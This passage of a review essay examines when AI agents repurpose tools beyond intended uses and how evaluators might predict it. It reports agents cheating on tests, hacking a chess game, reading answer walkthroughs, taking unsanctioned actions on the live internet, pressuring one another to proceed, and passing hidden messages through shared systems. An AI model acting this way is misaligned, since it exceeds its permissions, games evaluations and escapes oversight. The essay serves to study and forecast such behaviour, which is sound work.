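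Yang and colleagues found experimental evidence that training can reduce a related behaviour. They first trained three small Qwen models on examples of choosing narrow tools, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving to strong tools too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of overreach fell from 64.9% to 27.0% of tasks, while its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks but had the same design, so the reduction may not extend to very different settings.

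General safety training was less reliable. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. AgentAlign cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of overreach rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a Ministral model, harmful behaviour fell by 56.9 points and overreach by only 6.3. Training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't teach it to be careful with its tools when a request is harmless.

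### Model capability

One would naturally expect more capable agents to repurpose tools more often, and older experiments with reinforcement learning gave this idea some support. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that more capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on while doing worse at what their designers wanted. Behaviour could change abruptly as capability increased. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, small models let a car join the motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road because merging slowed the other cars. This was reward hacking but not repurposing, since the models used the car's controls in the ordinary way.

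AISI's study of current models, published in July 2026, found no clear trend of this kind. AISI looked for cheating in tests where a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Cheating meant using a shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. Another language model read the record of each run and flagged possible cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model.

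| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The differences between models from the same company are small enough to be chance. The gap between companies is wider, as OpenAI's models average 12.7% and Anthropic's average 8.4%. AISI concludes that training methods have a substantial influence and that raw capability is not the only factor. That is reasonable, but five advanced models from two companies cover a narrow range of ability. The rates are lower bounds, because the monitoring model may have missed some cases.

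Repurposing is also hard to predict from a model's developer. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a later AISI investigation of 122 runs of a single security task. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions, even though Mythos Preview had the lowest rate in the earlier study. The quoted figures do not include the number of runs for each model, so a rate for Mythos 5 can't be calculated from them.

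In other tests, too, repurposing did not simply increase with capability. Sehwag and colleagues found little connection between a model's capability and its tendency to choose harmful tools. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, two small open models had the highest rates of overreach, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below 10%. The larger models in the locked-door game were also less likely to build the machine.

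These results concern how often models attempt unintended uses, and capability probably matters more for whether an attempt succeeds. Most of o1-preview's attempts to cheat at chess failed, as did most of Opus 4.6's attempts to obtain BrowseComp's answers. A more capable model would probably succeed more often in the same number of attempts. Pan and colleagues measured what agents had achieved by the end of training, while AISI counted attempts, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

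### Tools and permissions

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to measure whether giving an agent a tool makes it more likely to break rules. Their models handled simulated bank transfers. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments to get around the limit. Each request went to a model with no tools and to the same model with a transfer tool, under the same rules.

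Without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the rules. With tools, it broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of ordinary requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer ambiguously, for example as an internal correction. In one example, the text-only model refused to transfer $2,000, but the model with the tool sent $1,000 twice. The designers meant the tool for payments within the limit, and the agent combined two such payments to transfer a total they had forbidden.

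This was a controlled experiment, but part of its result follows from the design. A model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so that outcome lies outside its reachable set *R*. Comparing a model's text answers with its tool use is more informative. Even that comparison was less clear for the second model, Mistral 7B, which gave rule-breaking answers without tools in up to 18% of cases for some types of request. With tools, its rate ranged from zero for ordinary requests to 76% for ambiguous ones. Both models are old, and all the requests involved bank transfers. The experiment therefore supports testing agents with their tools, but 85% is not a typical rate for current agents.

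*Instrumental Choices* varied the rules but kept the tools the same. Making the policy vague raised shortcut use by 4.8 points over the baseline, and permitting the shortcut raised it by 6.2. When the shortcut was permitted but didn't help with the task, its use was 7.6 points lower than when it was both permitted and useful, so the agents were responding to usefulness as well as permission. Using a permitted shortcut departs less from the tools' intended uses than using a forbidden one, so the effect of permission is not direct evidence about repurposing.

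### Names, labels and instructions

A tool's name can affect whether an agent uses it. PropensityBench tested harmful tools under both alarming and harmless-sounding names, keeping their functions and warnings the same. OpenAI's o4-mini used the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when the name was alarming and 59.3% when it sounded harmless. In Norman's terms, the new name changed the tool's perceived affordances but not its real ones. The model evidently relied heavily on the name, despite the warnings.

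More useful labels can lower the risk. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated Yang and colleagues' 544 tasks with eight models. Adding each tool's level of authority to its description reduced overreach by up to 19.3 points, which cut the rate in half. Irrelevant information in the same format did not help, so the benefit came from the labels' content rather than just the added length.

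Written instructions have reduced repurposing more in some experiments than in others. Yang and colleagues reduced overreach by telling agents to prefer narrow tools and to retry them before using stronger ones, but the effect weakened as the narrow tools kept failing. OpenAI saw a much larger change on ExploitGym, where using the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from its products could reduce the tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so we can't tell how much the instructions contributed.

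Agents can also take instructions from each other. During the OpenAI incident, one agent recognised that an action on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. It went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. This is a single episode among agents that were already acting far outside their tasks, but a test of one agent working alone could not have produced it.

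### The incidents people hear about

Many of the best-known cases involve difficult tasks, long runs and advanced models, partly because evaluators favour such tests and watch them closely. If nobody examines short, routine jobs as carefully, minor repurposing in those jobs will go unreported, and difficulty will seem to matter more than it does.

How organisations collect incidents adds to this problem. According to its *June 2026 progress report*, METR collects incidents from private reports by companies, cheating in its own tests, and public documents such as system cards. This is a good way to find varied examples, but not a random sample of what agents do. OpenAI's correlations are less selective in one respect, since they cover whole sets of tasks and training runs, but the company chose those sets because something had already gone wrong.

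The controlled experiments avoid most of this selection, but they use simpler tasks with more obvious shortcuts. The table combines both kinds of evidence. Its ratings apply to evidence about repurposing and closely related behaviour.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked planned route | More shortcuts | Fairly strong: a controlled experiment and OpenAI's correlation agree, but the effect varies greatly between models |
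| Repeated tool failures | More overreach | Moderate: researchers caused the failures but compared choices within the same runs |
| Urgency or high stakes | Unclear | Mixed: experiments disagree, and urgency often rises with time spent stuck |
| Longer runs and more reasoning | Probably more repurposing | Weak: correlational, with task difficulty as a likely confound |
| Training that rewards shortcuts | Probably more repurposing | Moderate: the mechanism is clear, but the observed trend is correlational |
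| Training to prefer narrow tools | Less overreach | Moderate: experimental, in three small models |
| Greater capability | No clear effect on attempts; probably more successes | Weak: correlational, from a small range of models |
| Access to tools that can act | More rule-breaking | Moderate: experimental, but partly true by definition |
| Vague rules or permission | More shortcuts | Moderate: experimental, with small effects |
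| Clear rules or a way to report a blocked task | Fewer shortcuts | Moderate: experimental, but from a small follow-up on two models |
| Names and labels that show a tool's risk | Less harmful use and overreach | Fairly strong for choices between known tools; untested for finding new uses |

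## Can repurposing be predicted before an agent is deployed?

An evaluator can know that a blocked route makes shortcuts more likely without knowing which shortcut an agent will find. For example, they might know that a task is impossible and expect some kind of trouble, but not a message board.

One way to make a more specific prediction is to try to compute the reachable set *R* by working out what an agent could do with its tools. Another is to extrapolate from the agent's trial runs to try to predict how the found set *F* will grow.

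### Describing tools as rules

Automated planning, an old branch of AI, offers a precise way to predict repurposing from an agent's tools. A planning domain consists of states and the actions that change them. A state is a list of facts that are true at some moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it adds or removes. A planning problem adds a starting state and a goal. A plan solves the problem if taking its actions in order leads from the starting state to one in which the goal holds.

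Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, use this framework to define problems that call for an improvised solution. Like Tian and colleagues' later test, theirs takes its name from a television hero who escapes danger with everyday objects. They distinguish the agent's current description of its surroundings, *D*, from the world, *W*, which contains everything that an agent of its kind can perceive and do. A MacGyver problem is one whose goal the agent can reach in *W* but not in *D*:

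goal ∈ reach(*W*) \ reach(*D*)

In one of Sarathy and Scheutz's examples, a robot arm has to move a block without touching it. Its rules let it move things only by grasping them, so no plan exists. There is a towel on the table. If the robot learns that a towel can cover a block and that it can push covered objects, the problem becomes one that any planning program can solve. They call this added knowledge a domain extension.

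The formula closely resembles *R* \ *I*, the set of unintended capabilities. But to predict repurposing, *D* should be the evaluator's description rather than the agent's. A coding agent that knows a version history may contain later fixes does not face a MacGyver problem when it reads one of those fixes. The evaluator's description is incomplete in this case, because the evaluator thought of the history as a record of the past.

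Another example shows how a tool description can be incomplete. An agent has to tighten a screw, but its screwdriver is missing and a coin is nearby. The agent can select a tool only if it is *designed for* the fastener. This rule makes intended use a precondition, as if it were a physical limit. Replacing "designed for" with "has a stiff edge that fits the slot" would let a planner select the coin. Evaluators make the same mistake in prose when they describe a package service only as a way to install packages.

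### The calendar again

The two office assistants' shared calendar is simple enough to write out in full. At the start, all slots are free, and purchasing knows the delivery date, *d*, but sales does not. The goal is for sales to know *d*. Someone who thinks of the calendar as a record of bookings might write two rules:

- **book(*x*, *t*)**: needs slot *t* to be free; makes *t* booked and no longer free.
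- **read(*x*, *t*)**: needs *t* to be booked; makes assistant *x* know that *t* is booked.

Applying these rules repeatedly produces only bookings and knowledge of bookings. The delivery date never leaves purchasing, so no plan can achieve the goal.

Now suppose the description includes the titles. An assistant can put any text *m* that it knows into a title, and reading an event returns its title:

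- **book(*x*, *t*, *m*)**: needs *t* to be free and *x* to know *m*; makes *t* booked with title *m*.
- **read(*x*, *t*)**: needs *t* to have title *m*; makes *x* know *m*.

A two-action plan now exists in which purchasing reserves six o'clock on Sunday with the title *d* and sales reads that slot. In the original story, sales asked a question first, which takes two more actions of the same kind. The calculation doesn't need the question, because it determines only whether purchasing could write the date, not why it would.

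Neither addition is enough without the other.

| | Reading returns only times | Reading returns titles |
|---|---|---|
| **Titles come from a fixed menu** | Sales cannot learn *d* | Sales cannot learn *d* |
| **Titles hold free text** | *d* is in the calendar, but sales cannot read it | Sales can learn *d* |

The three negative results hold only for these rules. The assistants could communicate through start times if they shared a code, but no rule here lets a reader infer anything from a start time. Adding such a rule would make messaging possible in all four cases. A plan therefore shows that a use is possible if the rules are true, but the absence of a plan shows only that the use does not follow from the rules as written.

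Anyone who has written down both facts about titles can see what follows without a computer. The calculation would be more useful with dozens of tools, where an evaluator might approve each permission separately and overlook a combination. The evaluator also has to choose which goals to check, since a full list of reachable facts would consist mostly of harmless bookings. An evaluator could ask whether one agent can learn something only another agent knew, or whether an agent can change the data that determine its score. These questions are general enough that nobody has to think of event titles or board files first.

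Someone still has to supply the facts. *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction* (2020) describes a planner that looked up alternative uses of objects in large knowledge bases. Language models can also suggest additions. A sample prompt in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) lists bus and taxi links between cities that don't allow the required trip, and asks a model for the most reasonable additions that would make it possible. *PDDLCoder* (2026) includes a prompt for repairing planning files that have no solution. To predict repurposing, someone would need to check each suggestion against the real tools, because an addition that makes the plan work in the file may not be true of them.

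### Can a program always work out what follows?

Even a complete set of rules can be hard to analyse. Sarathy and Scheutz prove that a program can always decide whether something is a MacGyver problem, because their worlds have a finite number of states and the program can search them all. But in the worst case, the memory it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description.

Four decades earlier, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) reached a more discouraging result in computer security. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, they studied whether a permission can spread to someone who should not have it. Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands check for certain rights and then add or remove rights, or create or destroy subjects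 and objects. For instance, Sam might create a file and then, as its owner, give Joe the right to read it.

A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not already contain it. Leaks aren't necessarily bad, since sharing a file causes one. The worrying leaks are those that can happen without help from a trusted subject, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before asking whether a right can leak.

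Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can correctly determine, for every system, whether it can leak a particular right. Their proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers with an unlimited tape. No program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a table that imitates any such machine. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and the machine's moves become commands. The system then leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so a program that could decide every leak question could also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

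The proof requires an unlimited supply of new subjects. Real computers have finite storage, which makes the question decidable, but Harrison and colleagues showed that it is still very hard to decide in general, even when no command can create anything. They also gave a procedure for deciding it in systems where every command performs a single operation, though they considered such systems too restricted to be interesting. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in a proof about how hard that restricted case is, and offered a correction in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

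Other restrictions make the question easy. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder in the same year described a system for which a program can answer it in time proportional to the system's size. Their take-grant model is a network of arrows labelled with rights. If *x* has the "take" right over *y*, it can copy any right that *y* has. If *x* has the "grant" right over *y*, it can give *y* any of its own rights. If every party is active and willing to cooperate, one party can obtain another's rights exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point.

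Undecidability is therefore a weak reason for missing the recorded cases. Harrison and colleagues concluded that designers should study particular systems or restricted kinds of system, such as one company's calendar. The more serious problem is that the question about leaks is too narrow. Both assistants could read and write the calendar from the start, so no right is transferred when they exchange messages, and a perfect leak checker would have found nothing wrong. It would also have missed what the chess models did, because they already had permission to write to the board's file. To catch these uses, the formal model has to include what agents can learn and what the data are for, as the calendar rules did with "knows".

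### Uses that nobody can list

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that nobody can list all of a tool's possible uses in advance. A screwdriver, for example, can tighten screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make the same point in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* about an engine block, which can also serve as a tractor's chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. They add that one use does not follow from another, so you can't deduce that an engine block will crack coconuts from knowing that it makes a good paperweight.

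From this, Roli and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that algorithms can recombine what they have but cannot find new affordances, and so "cannot jury-rig". In their view, every algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of categories. A planner could discover that an engine block can break a coconut if it had a rule that hard, sharp corners break breakable things, and knew that engine blocks have such corners and coconuts are breakable. But they argue that the use would then already be implicit in what its programmers had supplied.

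Unlike Kauffman's claim, which is about what a forecaster can list, the stronger claim is about what an agent can do. If it were true in the ordinary sense of the words, there would be little repurposing to predict.

Box surfing in hide-and-seek is not a counterexample by Roli and colleagues' standard, because it followed from the rules for moving and grabbing and so was not new. It was still a surprise. The seekers were products of an algorithm, nobody had told them that boxes could carry them, and their designers did not know it either. Roli and colleagues point out that a chess program's move may astonish its opponent but still follows from the rules. They say the same of Avida, a simulation of evolving digital organisms, in which an organism can exploit a "new" food source only because the programmers made it edible.

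The answer is right about the simulation, whose code fixed *R* from the beginning. But it defines "new" by what the rules allow, while the people affected care about what anyone knew. It also has an implausible consequence unless people are exempt. If the laws of physics already allowed someone to crack a coconut on an engine block, the first person to do it found nothing new. Roli and colleagues can resist this conclusion because they hold that no fixed set of rules captures the physical world the way code captures a simulation.

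A fairer test would therefore use physical objects. *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020) describes a learning robot that usually ended up with 12 affordances. The researchers analysed three, such as pushing one object with another, and called the others "unintended, but still valid". But these were correlations between quantities the robot was already tracking, and Roli and colleagues argue that a program can find correlations only between variables somebody has defined for it. Layzell's evolved radio is harder to reconcile with their argument. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm produced a circuit that used copper tracks as an aerial, although nothing in the program represented radio waves.

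The best remaining defence of *How Organisms Come to Know the World* is that nothing in Layzell's system wanted a signal. Layzell chose what to reward, and the algorithm varied its circuits blindly. The paper holds that affordances exist only for something with needs of its own, such as a living organism. On this view, an algorithm may stumble on a useful effect, but only the people watching recognise it as useful. Jaeger (2023) took up the argument again after large language models arrived. A comment in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that an internal history that shapes actions, one of the things algorithms supposedly lack, is just memory, which language models have in their trained weights. The comment doesn't address whether language models have needs of their own.

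The reply about goals is consistent, but no experiment on behaviour could refute it, so it has little bearing on prediction. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody could tell real agency from a good imitation, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more about living things. It may, but an evaluator needs to know whether the assistants will leave messages in the calendar, regardless of whether this counts as discovering a use.

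Kauffman's original point still holds, and it matters more for some tools than for others. The code of a closed simulation describes it completely, at least in principle. But an agent with a web browser can reach services whose code the evaluator has never seen, so its situation is closer to Layzell's laboratory.

### Counting options without naming them

If nobody can list the uses, it might help to measure how many different things an agent can bring about, whatever they are for. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. It treats the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and what the agent later senses as the output. Empowerment is the channel's capacity:

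*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the current state, *A* is the action and *S*′ is the result. The mutual information *I* measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result, and the maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions. If each action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so an agent that can produce eight different results has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

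The maximum matters a lot for repurposing. In an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), an agent has 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing and one of which does something else. If it picks actions at random, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. The maximum, or capacity, is one bit because the agent can choose between two results. Like the hundredth action, an unplanned use is often rare in ordinary behaviour but always available.

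A variant of the measure would have revealed the calendar channel. It takes the output to be what the purchasing assistant sees, instead of what the sales assistant later sees. A choice among 48 start times then has a capacity of 5.6 bits, and a 20-letter title adds about 94 bits. Someone could notice that one assistant can influence the other this much without having thought of the calendar as a way to send messages.

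Calculating a capacity requires a model of what every action does, so the evaluator again faces the problem of describing those effects. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, avoid this by estimating from records of runs. They train a system to predict a later observation, both from the current observation alone and from the current observation and the action together. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the agent has. On small puzzles where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates tracked them well.

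The most relevant test used a shopping site's administration pages, which agents could reach only by finding a username and password and logging in. GPT-4o, with a short memory of its previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects approximation error.) The method detected when the agent's options expanded, without anyone labelling logins as important.

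Song and colleagues also found that a Qwen model performed poorly on tasks involving a copy of Reddit but had a high score for empowerment. In 40% of its runs, the model had left the test's own server and gone to real websites. The researchers regard this as a flaw. The score was a misleading measure of skill, but it was a useful warning that the agent was reaching outcomes outside the intended set.

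Using this as a forecast has two problems. Song and colleagues measure influence under the agent's actual behaviour, not the maximum, so an agent that almost never takes the hundredth action would score close to zero. Their estimate therefore describes *F* more than *R*. The method can also give false alarms. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, smaller models scored higher because they made up many kinds of invalid tool call and received many different error messages. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment leaves out influence over other agents' beliefs, which is what a message board provides. The models in these experiments were fairly old, and nobody has tried the method on the recorded cases of repurposing.

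### What 300 clean runs show

Trial runs avoid the need for a description, because the real tools do whatever they do. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 300 times and never sees it repurpose anything. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the largest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

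For any large number of runs *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*. A bound of 1% means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would find no repurposing. The test can't rule out a rate near 1%, but it doesn't show that the rate is probably that high.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events at that rate in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 1,000 |
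| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

The bound assumes the evaluator would have noticed the event. If a monitor catches only half of all cases, 300 clean records are compatible with a true rate of about 2%. A monitor is presumably most likely to miss unfamiliar uses.

When the runs reveal some unplanned uses, a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing can estimate the chance that the next run will reveal a new one. If each run shows at most one use, that chance is roughly the number of uses seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. For example, if six different uses each appeared once in 300 runs, the estimate would be about 2%. The formula doesn't predict what the next use will be or how much harm it might do.

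### One discovery among many agents

A rate per agent can also be misleading when agents share what they find. Suppose each agent has a 0.001 chance of discovering some use. A test of 300 separate runs would miss it about 74% of the time. But among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one discovers it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

Without communication, an average of 1.2 of the 1,200 agents would know about the unintended use. If an agent that discovers it can tell all the others, all 1,200 would know about it in 70% of cases, for an average of about 840. Each agent is still equally likely to discover the use on its own, but the expected number able to exploit it is 700 times higher.

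Sharing helps even more when a use has several parts. Suppose a use depends on three separate facts, and each agent has a 1% chance of noticing any one of them. An agent working alone will notice all three about once in a million runs, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents does so is only about 0.1%. If those agents share notes, the group will almost certainly have all three facts, since about 12 agents will notice each one.

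The events at OpenAI followed this pattern. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and that one agent started the main message board and more than 50 others joined within hours. The agents also reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. If each of 20,000 agents had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a discovery, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one of them would make it.

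These figures depend heavily on the agents being independent, and copies of one model working on similar tasks are not. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of making the discovery in one set-up out of every hundred and no chance in the rest, which still averages 0.001. Then the probability that any of 1,200 agents in the same set-up makes the discovery is about 1%, not 70%, but if any do, about 120 will make it separately. An evaluator who tested one set-up 300 times would learn almost nothing about the others.

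### Forecasting from near misses

Two runs without misbehaviour both count as zero, even if the agent came much closer to misbehaving in one of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a certain behaviour. A prompt that has produced only harmless answers may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

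In a large deployment, most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore ask how high the worst prompt out of *n* is likely to be. They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare peaks, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

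log(fraction of prompts scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative

For the worst of *n* prompts, this fraction is 1/*n*, so that prompt's score is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

The line means that −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The same factor gives 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a probability of about 1 in 2,400, even though the test would probably have produced no bad answers.

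Jones and colleagues used small tests to forecast how likely a model would be to give instructions for making dangerous substances in a larger deployment. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to estimate the highest probability that any one prompt would elicit the instructions in a deployment of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast 90,000 prompts from 900. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the probability in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for theirs.

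They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how many sets would lead it to choose a bad action were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. A factor of 11 is a large error, but such a forecast can still distinguish a behaviour that will appear daily from one that may never appear.

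For repurposing, the prompt would correspond to a task with its tools, and the elicitation probability to the share of runs in which the agent finds an unplanned use. This share is much harder to measure. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific text directly from the model, without generating any answers. No single text corresponds to repurposing a tool, so an evaluator would have to run each task many times. When the researchers tried repeated sampling, they needed at least a million short answers. Most evaluators would be unable to do a million agent runs that each last hours.

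Multiple-choice questions would be easier to run, but they name the bad action as one of the options. They therefore measure how likely a model is to take the action once it has been suggested, but not how likely the model is to think of it on its own, which could be the lower of the two probabilities.

### When the tools or the model change

Jones and colleagues studied only a change in the number of prompts, and assumed that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. Their largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests, so forecasts for billions of requests would depend on the line staying straight well beyond the range they checked.

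Adding a new tool breaks the assumption, and more data can't fix this. While only one assistant is connected to the calendar, the chance of an exchange between assistants is zero, because the exchange is outside *R*. The score for a probability of zero is minus infinity, so no line can be fitted to such points. Connecting a second assistant might immediately raise the rate to 5 in 100. The rule-based calculation handles this kind of change better, because an evaluator can add the second assistant to the rules and see that a message has become possible, though not how often one will appear.

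A new model can change the rates greatly while leaving *R* almost unchanged. In Palisade's chess test, o3 hacked the game more than twice as often as the older o1-preview attempted to. No one could have predicted that jump from runs of the older model. There is also no reliable rule for adjusting an old rate, because measures of general capability have been poor predictors of how often models try such things.

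At OpenAI, the agents' tools changed between one set of evaluations and the next. The company closed off the agents' original way of leaving messages in early July 2026, and within days agents found another. According to OpenAI, the model running these agents had been in training while the earlier message board existed. A forecast based on the previous month's runs would have applied to a service that no longer worked the same way.

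## Do tests of intended uses underestimate what an agent can do?

Most capability evaluations are not designed to predict new uses. They score an agent on tasks with an intended solution. Companies and governments then use the score to judge what the agent could do at work or on the open internet, where it may use any method it finds. The score may underestimate what the agent could do there, or overestimate it if the agent solved some of the tasks in ways that would not work anywhere else.

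### What a planned-route score leaves out

Every success comes either by the planned route or by a shortcut. For a given agent, task and environment, therefore,

P(success) = P(success by the planned route) + P(success by a shortcut)

The last term can't be negative, so apart from sampling error, a test that credits only the planned route can't overstate how often the agent reaches the goal. It can understate that rate by a lot. The test also covers only the goals somebody thought to set. For example, no score on ExploitGym's security tasks could have shown that OpenAI's agents were able to exchange messages.

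Evaluators also close shortcuts when they find them. When METR (2026) revised its main set of software tasks in January, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. These changes make the tasks a better test of skill. But few companies check their own computers this way before an agent starts work on them, so a deployed agent may have shortcuts available of the kind that evaluators removed.

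Deployment often adds tools and time as well. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks, from finding a password in a set of files to setting up a language model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warned that the results for these four agents did not set an upper limit on the risk from the underlying models, because somebody could later train the models further, write a better harness or build tools that made websites easier for them to use.

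METR attached a similar condition to its finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, was a low-risk step up from earlier models. It assumed "no risk-critical changes to affordances", meaning what the model has access to. A company that connects such a model to a new service changes the access METR assumed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some faults may appear only in real use, so tests before deployment would miss them.

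Marking shortcuts as failures can also hide abilities that matter outside the test. In CVE-Bench, a security test, an agent has to show that it can exploit a known flaw in a program by causing a particular effect on the server that runs it, such as an outage. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran a private version with 15 tasks and found that several models had caused the effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, overwhelmed a server with data. This didn't show that it could exploit the flaw, but it would have caused an outage on a real server too. Hamin and Edelman report that at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench runs succeeded without using the flaw.

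In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss the general argument that an agent's success is a sign of capability even if nobody foresaw its method, and that evaluators should not dictate the method. They call this argument "a win is a win" and reject it, although they accept that shortcuts show some capability, possibly an important one.

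### Answers that exist only in the test

Cybench, another security test, is CAISI's clearest example of the opposite error. It consists of "capture-the-flag" challenges from past hacking competitions, in which competitors break into a program or examine files to find a secret string, the flag. People often publish walkthroughs after a competition. CAISI gave its agents a command line and Python to solve 40 of these challenges, and some agents used them to look for the walkthroughs. GPT-5 solved challenges this way three times and o3 once, and CAISI found no such solutions by the other models it checked. In a separate case, agents found a flag that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

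Counting these runs as successes would overstate both the agents' skill at breaking into software and their reach in deployment. The walkthrough was in the reachable set *R* during the test, but nobody has published one for a system that hasn't been broken into yet. *R* depends on the environment, so the test set and the deployment set can each contain outcomes that the other lacks. The rule that a planned-route score can't overstate reach therefore holds only within one environment.

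CAISI found little of this kind of inflation. Agents looked up published walkthroughs and flags in 0.3% of its Cybench runs, and newer code in 0.1% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems. Both figures are lower bounds, because CAISI searched the records with a language model, which may have missed some cases. Other evaluators have found much more. According to NIST, performance fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked its agents' access to Hugging Face, which hosts many tests along with their answers. One coding model's score fell by over 20 points when Jain blocked access to the version history and most of the web.

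CAISI also found that models tried shortcuts far more often than the shortcuts worked. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. An evaluator who measured only the effect of shortcuts on scores would therefore hardly notice how often models try them.

A deployed agent may also face tighter limits than a tested one. Evaluators sometimes loosen the limits to find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse. In the 2023 tests, when an agent refused a task, the people overseeing it rewrote the refusal as a plan to do the task and had the agent continue from there. They had to do this ten times in a test of whether an agent could trick a volunteer into giving up a password. An ordinary customer can't edit a model's output like this. Customers may also pay for less computing time than a government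 institute does, and a company may restrict its agents' permissions or monitor what they do.

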